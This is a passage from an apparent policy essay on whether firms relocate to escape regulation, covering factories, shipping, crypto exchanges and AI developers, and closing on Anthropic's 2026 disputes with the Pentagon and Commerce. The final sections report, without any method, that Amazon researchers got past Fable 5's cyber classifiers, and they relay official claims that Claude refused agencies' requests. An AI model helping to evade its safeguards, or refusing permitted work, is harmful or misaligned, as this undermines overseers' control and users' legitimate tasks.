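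The effects are much larger over short distances. In New York State in the 1980s, counties under strict federal air-quality rules attracted nearly 63% fewer relocating plants than other counties. A comparison between whole states found no systematic effect on where companies built new plants. Neighbouring counties offer much the same workers, suppliers and customers, so S and I are close to zero and even a modest saving can decide where a plant goes. S and I are usually larger across a national border.

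Existing plants behaved differently from new ones. In American counties with strict air pollution rules, existing plants were less likely to close between 1982 and 1988 than plants elsewhere, but they grew more slowly. American multinationals in strictly regulated counties expanded their foreign assets by 5.3% and their foreign output by 9%. British data showed no similar effect, and Dechezleprêtre and Sato consider the evidence on foreign investment unresolved. The effect is hard to measure partly because governments often exempt the industries they fear losing.

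Averages can also hide effects in industries that move easily, which economists call footloose. Karlsson (2025), in *Do stringent environmental regulations really hurt competitiveness?*, examined trade between 31 countries from 1990 to 2006. He found no effect across manufacturing as a whole. In the five dirtiest sectors, a 10% increase in the strictness of an exporter's environmental rules relative to the importer's cut exports by 1.1%. When he tested nine sectors separately and corrected for the number of tests, the effect held only in iron and steel, industrial chemicals and other chemicals, which earlier researchers had classed as footloose.

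Karlsson's working paper has not been peer reviewed, and its result for the dirtiest sectors disappears in some versions of his model. The result is also about exports, which can fall without any company moving. Karlsson suggests that pollution havens may have become more common as trade barriers fell, given that most of the studies that found no evidence of them used data from before 1990.

Car battery recycling is a clearer case. *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation* (Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen, 2022) examined what happened after the United States tightened its limit on airborne lead in 2009. Lead in the air fell sharply near the American plants, but exports of used batteries to Mexico rose markedly, and Mexican recyclers increased production relative to comparable industries. Used batteries are easy to transport, and Mexico already had recycling plants. Births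 within two miles of the Mexican plants had worse outcomes than births slightly further away, including more cases of low birthweight, according to *Tighter US Lead Pollution Standards Shifted Industry to Mexico*, a summary from the NBER, an American economic research organisation. Tiebout's model leaves out this situation, in which one country's rule cleans its own air but harms families in another.

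By contrast, Colmer, Martin and colleagues found no sign that Europe's carbon market led manufacturers to outsource production to unregulated firms or markets. In *Does pricing carbon mitigate climate change?*, they estimate that it led manufacturers to cut emissions by 14–16%, with no detectable loss of business. For an earlier version of the paper, Colmer and colleagues compared regulated with unregulated companies among almost 4,000 French manufacturers. But governments gave factories many of their emission permits free, partly to keep them from leaving, so these results may not hold for a company that pays the full price.

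Departures may also be hard to reverse, so repealing a rule would not necessarily bring an industry back. OECD's *Foreign direct investment and energy prices* found that companies put a slightly larger share of their assets abroad when energy prices rose at home, but did not bring those assets back when prices fell.

### Ships and cryptocurrency exchanges

Every merchant ship has a nationality, shown by its flag, and the flag state's law governs its safety, taxes and crew on the high seas. An owner can change the flag by filling in forms and paying a fee. In 1922 the American owner of two liners, the Reliance and the Resolute, moved them to the Panamanian flag so that passengers could drink during Prohibition. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, which trade unions call flags of convenience, now register more than 40% of the world's shipping tonnage, although most of the owners live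 elsewhere. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state, but governments have done little to enforce the requirement.

In the relocation condition, M is tiny, and S and I are almost zero because a ship registered in Liberia can use the same ports and hire the same crews as before. Even a small saving in tax and wages is therefore enough to justify the move.

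Governments regained some control by regulating the ships that called at their ports. In 1982 fourteen European maritime authorities agreed to inspect foreign ships and detain unsafe ones. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill, Congress passed a law in 1990 that phased in double hulls for oil tankers calling at American ports, whatever their flag. Two years later the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, adopted a similar requirement worldwide. The Liberian and Marshall Islands registers now have good inspection records in European ports, plausibly because owners avoid a flag that gets their ships detained. Competition between registries began to reward safety once port rules made unsafe ships expensive, but it did much less for crews' wages, which port inspectors do not set.

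Cryptocurrency exchanges, websites for trading digital currencies, can move almost as easily. Binance, the largest, began in China in 2017 and left for Japan when China banned exchanges that year. After Japan's regulator warned it in 2018 for operating without registration, Binance announced a move to Malta. Malta's regulator said in 2020 that it had never licensed the company. For years Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, maintained that it had no headquarters.

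Binance still had American customers. In November 2023 it pleaded guilty to breaking American laws on money laundering and sanctions and agreed to pay $4.3 billion. Zhao later served four months in an American prison. Moving did not put the company outside American law, but it probably slowed enforcement, and Binance grew very rich in the meantime. A company can therefore still gain by moving when a rule applies wherever it is based, if the regulator needs six years to enforce that rule.

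A government that welcomes a company may stop protecting it once the company becomes an embarrassment. In 2021 FTX, another exchange, moved from Hong Kong to the Bahamas, where the government had recently passed a law to attract such businesses. When FTX collapsed a year later, Bahamian police arrested its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, and the government extradited him to the United States.

### Self-driving cars and seabed mining

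In December 2016 Uber began carrying passengers in self-driving cars in San Francisco without the test permit that California required. Uber argued that the rule did not apply because its cars needed a human behind the wheel. When the state revoked the registration of the 16 cars, Uber sent them by lorry to Arizona, which required no special permit and whose governor, Doug Ducey, had invited the company.

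The permit cost $150, and about twenty companies already had one. Uber mainly avoided having to report crashes and the occasions when a driver had to take over, and it avoided setting a precedent by accepting the rule. By March 2017 it had applied for a Californian permit and received one. A year later one of its cars struck and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Ducey suspended the tests, and Uber closed its programme in the state. Uber's headquarters never left San Francisco, and its partial exit took only a few lorries and let it avoid the permit for less than three months. The episode is therefore weak evidence that technology companies flee regulation, though people sometimes cite it as proof.

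The Metals Company, based in Vancouver, wants to collect metal-rich nodules from the floor of the Pacific. Nauru and Tonga sponsored its subsidiaries, which held exploration contracts from the International Seabed Authority, the body that governs mining in international waters under the Convention on the Law of the Sea. The Authority's members spent years negotiating rules for commercial mining without finishing them. In April 2025 the company's American subsidiary applied to the US government for a mining permit instead. The United States never joined the convention and has had its own seabed mining law since 1980. Days before the application, President Trump had signed an order to speed up such permits.

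The company asked a different government for permission, without having to move the nodules or the ship. The Authority's secretary-general objected, and its governing council opened an inquiry into whether contractors were meeting their obligations. The Authority has no police, but its members have some power over the business. Allseas, the contractor with the mining ship, is Swiss, and the Metals Company planned to have nodules processed in Japan. Both countries are parties to the convention and could forbid their companies to take part. If they did, I would rise, and an American permit would be worth much less.

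### Movers and stayers

Some of the companies that moved were large or owned heavy assets, such as oil tankers. Moving was cheap because the rules applied to something easy to move: a flag, a registered office, 16 cars or an application form. A steelworks stays put under air-quality rules because those rules apply to the furnace, which is hard to move. A legislator who wants to know whether a rule will drive companies out should therefore ask how easily a company can move the thing the rule applies to, rather than how large or rich the company is.

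Access to customers mattered as much. Shipowners and exchanges could serve the same customers after moving, which kept S low. When a government used its control over access to those customers, as with double-hull requirements and the prosecution of Binance, firms could no longer escape its rules by moving.

In each of these moves, some government was also willing to take the business. Panama, Malta, the Bahamas and Arizona wanted the fees, jobs or publicity, and the United States wanted the metals. The welcome proved unreliable in Malta, where Binance never obtained a licence, and in Arizona, which suspended Uber's tests after a single death.

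The home governments hardly resisted. China wanted the exchanges gone. California would have let Uber stay for a $150 fee. After the Second World War, Washington let American shipowners fly Panamanian and Liberian flags, partly because the Navy expected it could requisition the ships in wartime.

Case histories like these exaggerate how often companies move, since a company that considers leaving and decides against it rarely makes the news. The studies of factories include those that stayed and find far less movement. Neither kind of evidence gives a good estimate of p for a company whose government is determined to keep it, because none of the governments involved tried very hard to stop companies from leaving.

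## What have AI developers done when they disliked a rule?

AI developers have relocated far less than shipowners or cryptocurrency exchanges. Since 2023 they have occasionally warned that they or their staff might leave a market or an American state, but more often they have kept a product out of a market for a while. The table lists the best-known cases, along with two offers that European governments made or proposed to Anthropic in 2026.

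| Date | Company | Rule or dispute | What was said or done | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | OpenAI | Order from Italy's privacy regulator | OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy | It returned after four weeks with new privacy measures |
| May 2023 | OpenAI | Draft EU AI Act | Its chief executive said it might "cease operating" in the EU | He took this back two days later; OpenAI stayed |
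| May 2023 | Google | EU privacy law | Google left the EU out of the wide launch of its chatbot, Bard | Bard arrived two months later |
| June 2024 | Meta | EU privacy law | Meta postponed its AI assistant in Europe | A text-only version arrived in March 2025 |
| June 2024 | Apple | EU Digital Markets Act | Apple withheld its AI features and two others | The AI features reached European iPhones in spring 2025 |
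| July 2024 | Meta | "Unpredictable" EU regulation | Meta withheld Llama models that process images | The licence for Llama 4 still excluded EU companies in April 2025 |
| August 2024 | OpenAI | California's SB 1047 | OpenAI warned that engineers and founders would leave the state | The governor vetoed the bill; OpenAI stayed |
| September 2025 | OpenAI | California's review of its restructuring | The press reported talk of leaving, and OpenAI denied any plan to | OpenAI agreed to keep its headquarters in California |
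| April 2026 | OpenAI | British energy costs and regulation | OpenAI put a data centre project on hold | It kept expanding its London office |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Dispute with the Pentagon | Britain drew up plans for a bigger London office and a second share listing | Anthropic took a bigger office; its headquarters stayed in San Francisco |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | US limits on foreign access to its models | Austria urged the EU to offer Anthropic a home | Its headquarters stayed in San Francisco |

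### Threats to leave

On 24 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company might "cease operating" in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, then still a draft (Perrigo, 2023, *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns*). He also said that OpenAI would try to comply, according to DW, and that he had heard the draft was "going to get pulled back". Two days later he tweeted that the company had no plans to leave.

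Members of the European Parliament had recently proposed making companies disclose the copyrighted material they used to train generative tools. Dragoș Tudorache, who was leading work on the draft, said he saw no reason for any company to "shy away from transparency" (Mukherjee and Coulter, *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI says has no plans to leave Europe*). Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch member who had also worked on it, said lawmakers would not be "blackmailed by American companies" (The Decoder, 2023).

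Despite OpenAI's threat to leave the EU, the final Act requires developers to publish a summary of the content used to train their models. OpenAI later opened an office in Dublin and signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. The Decoder had doubted from the start that OpenAI would leave such a large market to Google.

Carrying out the threat would have cost OpenAI its European customers and left it an American company under American law.

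California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to adopt safety plans, and would have let the state's attorney general sue them over catastrophic harm. In August 2024 Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, that the bill could lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had also paused talks about expanding its San Francisco offices. Wiener replied that the bill covered any developer doing business in California, wherever it had its headquarters.

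Governor Newsom vetoed the bill the following month. In his veto message, he noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, so he had the industry's presence in mind. But his stated objection was that the bill singled out models by cost and size, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. It is therefore unclear how much the warnings about companies leaving contributed to the veto.

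One owner of an AI company, Elon Musk, has carried out a threat to relocate. In July 2024, after California passed a law about transgender pupils, he announced that SpaceX and the social network X would move their headquarters from California to Texas. SpaceX kept its large factory near Los Angeles, and both companies stayed in the United States. The dispute was not about AI regulation, and a month later Musk publicly supported SB 1047.

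OpenAI's next dispute with California was over its legal structure. The company began as a non-profit and wanted to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, could have challenged the change because he supervises charitable assets. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal*, $19 billion in funding was at risk. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that executives had discussed leaving the state if regulators stood in the way. OpenAI responded that it had "no plans to leave", according to Hoodline's *OpenAI Denies WSJ Claim Executives Weighed California Exit Amid Regulatory Heat* (2025).

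Accounts of the negotiations conflict. A later press report described OpenAI as willing to leave California if Bonta blocked the plan. Altman wrote that he had told Bonta the company would not threaten to leave if the state sued.

The dispute ended with a memorandum of understanding, which the California Attorney General (2025) published on 27 October 2025. He agreed not to object to the restructuring, and OpenAI agreed to keep the headquarters of both the non-profit and the new corporation in California. OpenAI's promise is subject to the non-profit board's ability to advance OpenAI's mission and to the directors' duties under Delaware law. If the directors decided that those duties required a move, the non-profit would have to give the attorney general 21 days' written notice before consenting to it. He could hire experts to review the move at the non-profit's expense, but the memorandum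 does not expressly let him forbid it.

The memorandum also doesn't require OpenAI to keep its data centres or model weights in California, though its preamble mentions more hiring and office space there. If OpenAI never meant to leave, it gave up very little by making the promise about its headquarters, and both sides could present the promise as a success.

In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, California's new frontier AI law, by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed the charge, telling Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance". This response was predictable because the potential fines were so small.

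### Products held back

Developers have been much more willing to withhold products, which costs them some sales in one market for a limited time. In the first prominent case, Italy's data protection authority told OpenAI on 30 March 2023 to stop processing Italians' personal data, partly because the company had not properly informed people about its use of their data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it on 28 April, after adding an age check, clearer privacy notices and a form for Europeans who objected to the use of their data in training.

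The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that the output of Italian programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, fell by about half over the first two working days of the short suspension and then recovered. They also found that the use of tools for bypassing internet blocks rose sharply. A country that loses a service may therefore lose less than the company's sales figures suggest, because some residents keep using it unofficially.

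Google also delayed its Bard chatbot in the EU, leaving the bloc out when it opened Bard to users in about 180 countries and territories in May 2023. The Irish privacy regulator, which supervises Google for the whole EU, said in June that the company had not yet supplied an assessment of the risks to people's data. Google launched Bard in the EU in July, after giving users more information and more control over their data.

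Meta held out longer. In June 2024 the Irish regulator asked it to delay training its models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta replied that without those posts it could offer Europeans only a second-rate assistant, and postponed the launch. Nine months later it released a text-only assistant not trained on those posts, which suggests that the original objection was partly a bargaining position. In May 2025, about a year later than planned, Meta began training on public posts, having notified European users and given them a way to object.

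Meta also announced in July 2024 that it would not release its multimodal Llama models, which process images as well as text, in the EU, citing the "unpredictable" regulatory environment. Since Meta publishes the weights of Llama models for download, it enforced the exclusion through the licence, which gave no rights to companies based in the EU. European consumers could still use products that other companies had built on the models. The licence for Llama 4 contained the same exclusion in April 2025, so this partial exit continued after the assistant launched.

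Apple trains its own models, though it is not usually counted among the frontier developers. In June 2024 it said it would not bring Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for its devices, to the EU that year. It blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that makes the largest technology companies open their systems to rivals' products. European iPhones received the features at the end of March 2025, five months after American ones, while the Act was still in force. But iPhone Mirroring, which lets people control a phone from a computer, was still unavailable in the EU that September. Apple then called for the Act's repeal and cited the delayed features as evidence that it harmed consumers.

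In Hirschman's terms, Apple used a partial exit to strengthen its voice. A company that withholds a product shows a law's opponents what they might lose, and can release the product whenever it likes. But none of these delays led the EU to repeal the law. They mostly gave the companies time to satisfy a regulator or decide that they could accept the rule.

A company can win more by withholding a service in a smaller market. In February 2021 Facebook (now Meta) blocked news in Australia for about a week over a law that would have made it pay publishers. The government amended the law and Facebook restored the news. Meta tried the same thing in Canada in August 2023, but the government did not give way, and the block lasted more than two years. Google accepted a deal to pay Canadian publishers C$100 million a year. News was a minor part of Meta's business, so it could keep up the block without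 losing much. A developer that withdrew its main model from a large market would give up much more.

Companies can also hold back investment. In April 2026 OpenAI paused Stargate UK, a planned data centre project in England, citing energy costs and regulation. Industrial electricity is unusually expensive in Britain, so it is unclear from the announcement how much regulation contributed to the decision. OpenAI did not leave the country. Constantin (2026), in *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why*, listed OpenAI's first permanent British office among several recent expansions by American AI companies. OpenAI evidently still wanted to base staff in London while it thought Britain a poor place for a large data centre.

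### Offers from Britain and Austria

Anthropic has had more reason than most developers to look abroad since early 2026, when the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use Claude for surveillance in the United States or for autonomous weapons. Reuters' *Britain woos Anthropic expansion after US defence clash, FT reports* relayed a Financial Times report of 5 April that Britain's science and technology department had drawn up proposals to attract the company. They ranged from a larger London office to a dual listing, in which Anthropic would sell its shares on both the London and American stock markets. The prime minister's office supported the work, and officials planned to present the proposals to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, when he visited in late May.

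London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, went further than the reported proposals and wrote to Amodei inviting Anthropic to move to the city. He said London could offer a "stable, proportionate and pro-innovation environment", according to City AM's *UK eyes London expansion for Anthropic after US defence clash*. One person familiar with the government's plans told the Financial Times that a dual listing was "the dream". As reported, neither the department's proposals nor the mayor's letter included a promise of the computing power Anthropic would need to train its models in Britain.

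Anthropic already had about 200 employees in Britain at the time. Sixty were researchers, according to Mediafax's *Guvernul britanic încearcă să atragă startup-ul AI Anthropic*. The company then took space in London for 800 people, equal to about 15% of its worldwide workforce as of September. The National's *Anthropic expands in London as it looks beyond Pentagon dispute* quotes Anthropic as calling London one of its "most important research and commercial hubs outside the US". This was the closest the company came to a public answer, and it describes London as an addition to the American business.

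Anthropic might have expanded in London without Britain's offer. It had planned to triple its staff abroad months before its dispute with the Pentagon, and competitors with no such dispute were also moving into the city. Constantin reports that AI companies signed for 565,000 square feet of offices there in the first four months of 2026, compared with 211,000 in all of 2025, and a property executive attributed the rush to the supply of talent. Anthropic's expansion fits a trend that began without the British offer, though the offer might have affected the size or timing of its lease.

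Britain's hope that Anthropic would also list in London seems to have failed. Anthropic chose the Nasdaq, and small British investors could buy into the offering anyway. Law360's *Anthropic Loophole Could Cost UK Secondary Listings* reports that lawyers warn American companies may not bother with a London listing while they can reach British investors this way.

In June 2026 the US government temporarily stopped foreigners from using Anthropic's most advanced models. *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* (Koopman, 2026) reported that White House officials had signalled there was "zero chance" of an exemption for Britain. Alexander Pröll, Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, then wrote to the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, suggesting that the EU explore the "strategic establishment and participation of Anthropic" on its territory. Reuters reported the letter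 on 28 June in *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access* (2026).

Pröll wanted to offer legal certainty, market access, capital and a suitable set of values. According to Telegraph India's *Austria calls on European Union to host Anthropic amid US restrictions*, he did not explain how the move would work and acknowledged that people would doubt it was possible. Anthropic did not immediately comment. Knudsen (2026) reported in *USA åpner opp for Anthropic igjen* that the United States was already reopening access to the models by 1 July. The immediate reason for the proposal had therefore largely gone.

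Some of the offer had little value to Anthropic. It already had access to the European market whenever Washington allowed it, and it had no trouble raising capital in the United States. The Recursive, which covers European technology, also objected that a company in Europe would still depend on American chips and cloud providers, so Washington would keep much of its power over the company. Anthropic might have most wanted protection from its own government, but Pröll's letter did not say how Europe could provide that.

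Neither approach led Anthropic to move its headquarters, leadership or share listing out of the United States. It put more of its research and commercial work abroad by creating new jobs there. It challenged the Pentagon's designation in court and hired its first chief global affairs officer, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, as reported in August in *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy* (Constantin, 2026). In October it opened an office in Singapore and signed an AI safety agreement with the government there. The announcement gave no headcount, according to *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU* (Constantin, 2026), so the office is weak evidence of work leaving America.

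### Why an empty threat can still work

None of the threats in the table led to a relocation, and none was a threat to leave the United States. Altman talked about giving up customers in Europe, and the Californian disputes were about moving to another American state. The closest case in the wider industry is the move to Singapore by Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders that builds AI agents on other companies' models.

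The threats may still have influenced lawmakers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety rule is worth $100 million a year to a state's residents, and that the state would lose $1 billion a year in wages and taxes if a developer left. Lawmakers do better to drop the rule if they think there is more than a 10% chance that it would drive the developer out. Even a company that doesn't want to leave can benefit from persuading them that the chance is higher than that, and an anonymous remark to a newspaper might be enough.

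Counting departures cannot show whether a threat to leave worked, because a company will stay if lawmakers give in, or if they refuse and it was bluffing. The better test is what happened to the rule. By that test, Altman's threat in 2023 failed on the disclosure of training data. The warnings about SB 1047 may have helped to defeat the bill, but many other people opposed it for other reasons. OpenAI got its restructuring in 2025, though it accepted conditions on safety and governance as well as the promise about its headquarters, and it denies having threatened anybody.

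Bluffing about leaving can hurt a developer when lawmakers know the law better than their audience does. Wiener could answer the talk of departures by pointing out which developers his bill covered, and Altman's remark let European lawmakers present themselves as standing up to an American company. A developer that repeatedly says it will leave and then stays will also be less convincing when it really is prepared to go.

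The cases in the table are a biased sample because they come from disputes that reached the newspapers. The table is likely to miss decisions that involve no threat or office closure, such as a founder choosing San Francisco over Paris because she expects fewer rules there, or a company putting its next research team in London instead of Berlin. Rules are also most likely to influence decisions of this kind, as with the siting of new factories.

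Publicity can also exaggerate the effect of rules. A company whose European launch is late because its product isn't ready has an incentive to blame EU rules, and a company that wanted a London office anyway may let ministers take credit for it. To measure the decisions that companies don't publicise, researchers would need to go beyond counting threats and compare where developers founded companies, hired staff and built data centres before and after a rule changed, both there and in places where no rule changed.

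## What can a home government make its own developers do?

If a developer stays in the United States, the government can stop buying its products, bar other companies from using them in government work and forbid the developer to serve foreigners. In 2026 the US government did all three to Anthropic, using purchasing and export laws that Congress had passed before ChatGPT existed.

### How the powers work

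The mildest power is government purchasing. Like any customer, an agency can choose its suppliers and set conditions, and a developer that dislikes the conditions can turn down the sale. In January 2026, Pentagon head Pete Hegseth told officials to put a clause permitting "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

A supply-chain risk designation also limits what the Pentagon's other suppliers can use. The Pentagon can designate a company under two statutes, which Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* compares. Section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code covers the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a national security system, while the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage a product, extract data from it or otherwise manipulate it.

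The 2018 act lets officials remove a supplier's products from the Pentagon's systems and order contractors not to use them in their work for the department, though officials must normally notify the supplier and hear its answer first. An aircraft maker under such an order could not use the product to write software for a fighter jet, but it could probably still use it to design airliners.

The Defense Production Act, passed during the Korean War, lets the president require companies to supply what is needed for national defence.

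Export controls apply to a developer's dealings with others. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs them through the Export Administration Regulations, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The exporter first works out whether its goods, software or technology fall under the regulations, then checks whether the item, destination, recipient or intended use requires a licence. If so, it must apply to BIS and wait for permission.

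BIS usually publishes its licence requirements in advance, but it can also impose one immediately, without public consultation, by sending a company a private notice called an "is informed" letter. Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

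The regulations can apply even when nothing crosses a border. If a company in San Francisco shows controlled source code to an Indian engineer on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to India, which lawyers call a deemed export. The rule does not cover citizens or lawful permanent residents.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president block dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency. The Treasury uses it for sanctions, including a ban on providing some cloud services to Russia. But the act does not let the president restrict the exchange of "informational materials", such as books and films. A developer could argue that a chatbot's answers are informational materials too.

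### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude or enforce the bans by technical means. These facts were undisputed, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

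In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that surveillance law did not anticipate what AI can do with data about Americans. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

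On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. He threatened to designate the company a supply-chain risk if it refused, or possibly to use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the bans. The threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential to it.

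Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, a little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then posted that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic", as quoted in Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026). OpenAI and xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*.

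Hegseth's ban on commercial activity with Anthropic threatened the company much more than losing the contract did. Amazon and Google, which supply Anthropic and own shares in it, also sell cloud services to the military. Read literally, the ban would have made them choose between Anthropic and the military as customers.

On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic under both statutes. The Pentagon cancelled its contracts, began removing Claude from its systems and barred other contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor. On 9 March Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts.

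The government's security argument was that Claude might be unreliable in combat. The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) summarises evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had asserted that a possible military operation would break its terms. Officials feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, Thayer made a similar case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026). He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objected to a vital supplier keeping control over lawful military uses.

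Anthropic replied that the bans were contract terms and gave it no power to interfere with a running system. The refusals had happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had helped resolve them. The Pentagon had also granted Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, while the same bans were in force.

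### Why two courts disagreed

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The government had set out its whole rationale in a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions that Anthropic challenged. The government had also dropped its claim that Anthropic could get into Claude through a back door after delivery. Lin concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising them, and had denied it a fair hearing. She found that Anthropic did not meet Section 3252's definition of a supply-chain risk and that Hegseth had no authority to ban contractors from all business with the company. But she accepted that the Pentagon was free to buy AI from someone else.

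On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the designation under the 2018 act by two votes to one. The majority held that "any person" includes a supplier with no hostile intent. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the court thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the act requires the same malicious intent as Section 3252.

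The differences between the statutes explain only part of this disagreement. Lin found that officials acted because Anthropic had criticised them in public, whereas the appeals judges found that officials acted because the company had rejected a contract term. The record partly supports both accounts. The deadline concerned the contract, but Hegseth's ban went much further than changing suppliers required.

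For now, Lin's injunction blocks the broader ban, but the Pentagon can still keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* points out that officials could now use the act against other American suppliers whose terms conflict with military needs. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a cloud company that threatened to cut off service over unpaid bills would also be a supply-chain risk.

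Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Courts rarely grant such requests, but Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November.

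### The letter of 12 June

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of its most capable model. It gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted organisations to find and fix weaknesses in software. Everyone else could use Fable 5, in which separate AI systems called classifiers blocked requests that looked like preparation for a cyberattack.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. He required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model, or giving access to any foreign national anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

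Anthropic switched off both models for everyone within hours, although the letter did not require it to cut off Americans. It did so because the order took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to check each user's nationality. Its other models stayed online. Anthropic explained the decision that day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

The government acted after Amazon reported a way around Fable's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays the government's account, given by David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI. According to Sacks, the technique could turn Fable into a cyberweapon, and officials used export controls as a last resort after Anthropic refused their request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Officials may also have worried that a group linked to China had gained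 access to Mythos and could copy its abilities, but that claim rests on a single source, and Anthropic says nobody raised it with the company.

Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify some software weaknesses and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic called the finding narrow. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it reported that many less capable models found the same weaknesses, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model it tested could write the same demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from the previous year. Anthropic argued that if officials withdrew models on such grounds, no developer could release anything.

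The two sides were partly answering different questions. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) distinguishes two tests for controlling a model. The first is whether the model lets an adversary do something that other tools don't already allow. The second is whether the model has a dangerous ability, however common that ability is. Anthropic's comparison matters a great deal under the first test but very little under the second.

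Hoefer sees a serious case for the broader test, because nobody can take back a capability once it has spread. The test is also easier to apply, since officials don't need to know what every rival model can do. But if Anthropic's results are right, the government should have restricted GPT-5.5 under that test too. Rozenshtein reported that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. This weakens the security case for singling out Anthropic, though Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had an interest in the result. The comparison also covers only the technique that Amazon reported, and Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a much broader way past a model's safeguards.

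### How Anthropic got its models back

On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the order, but only for Mythos 5. About 100 organisations regained access, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable worldwide the next day, nineteen days after switching it off.

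Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by its own account, blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests, so programmers paid part of the price of the settlement. Anthropic made further commitments to the government:

- Officials get earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release.
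- Anthropic tells officials quickly about serious ways around its safeguards, and shares its reports on misuse before publishing them.
- It provides staff and a large amount of computing power for joint research and government testing.
- It works with the government and competitors on a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

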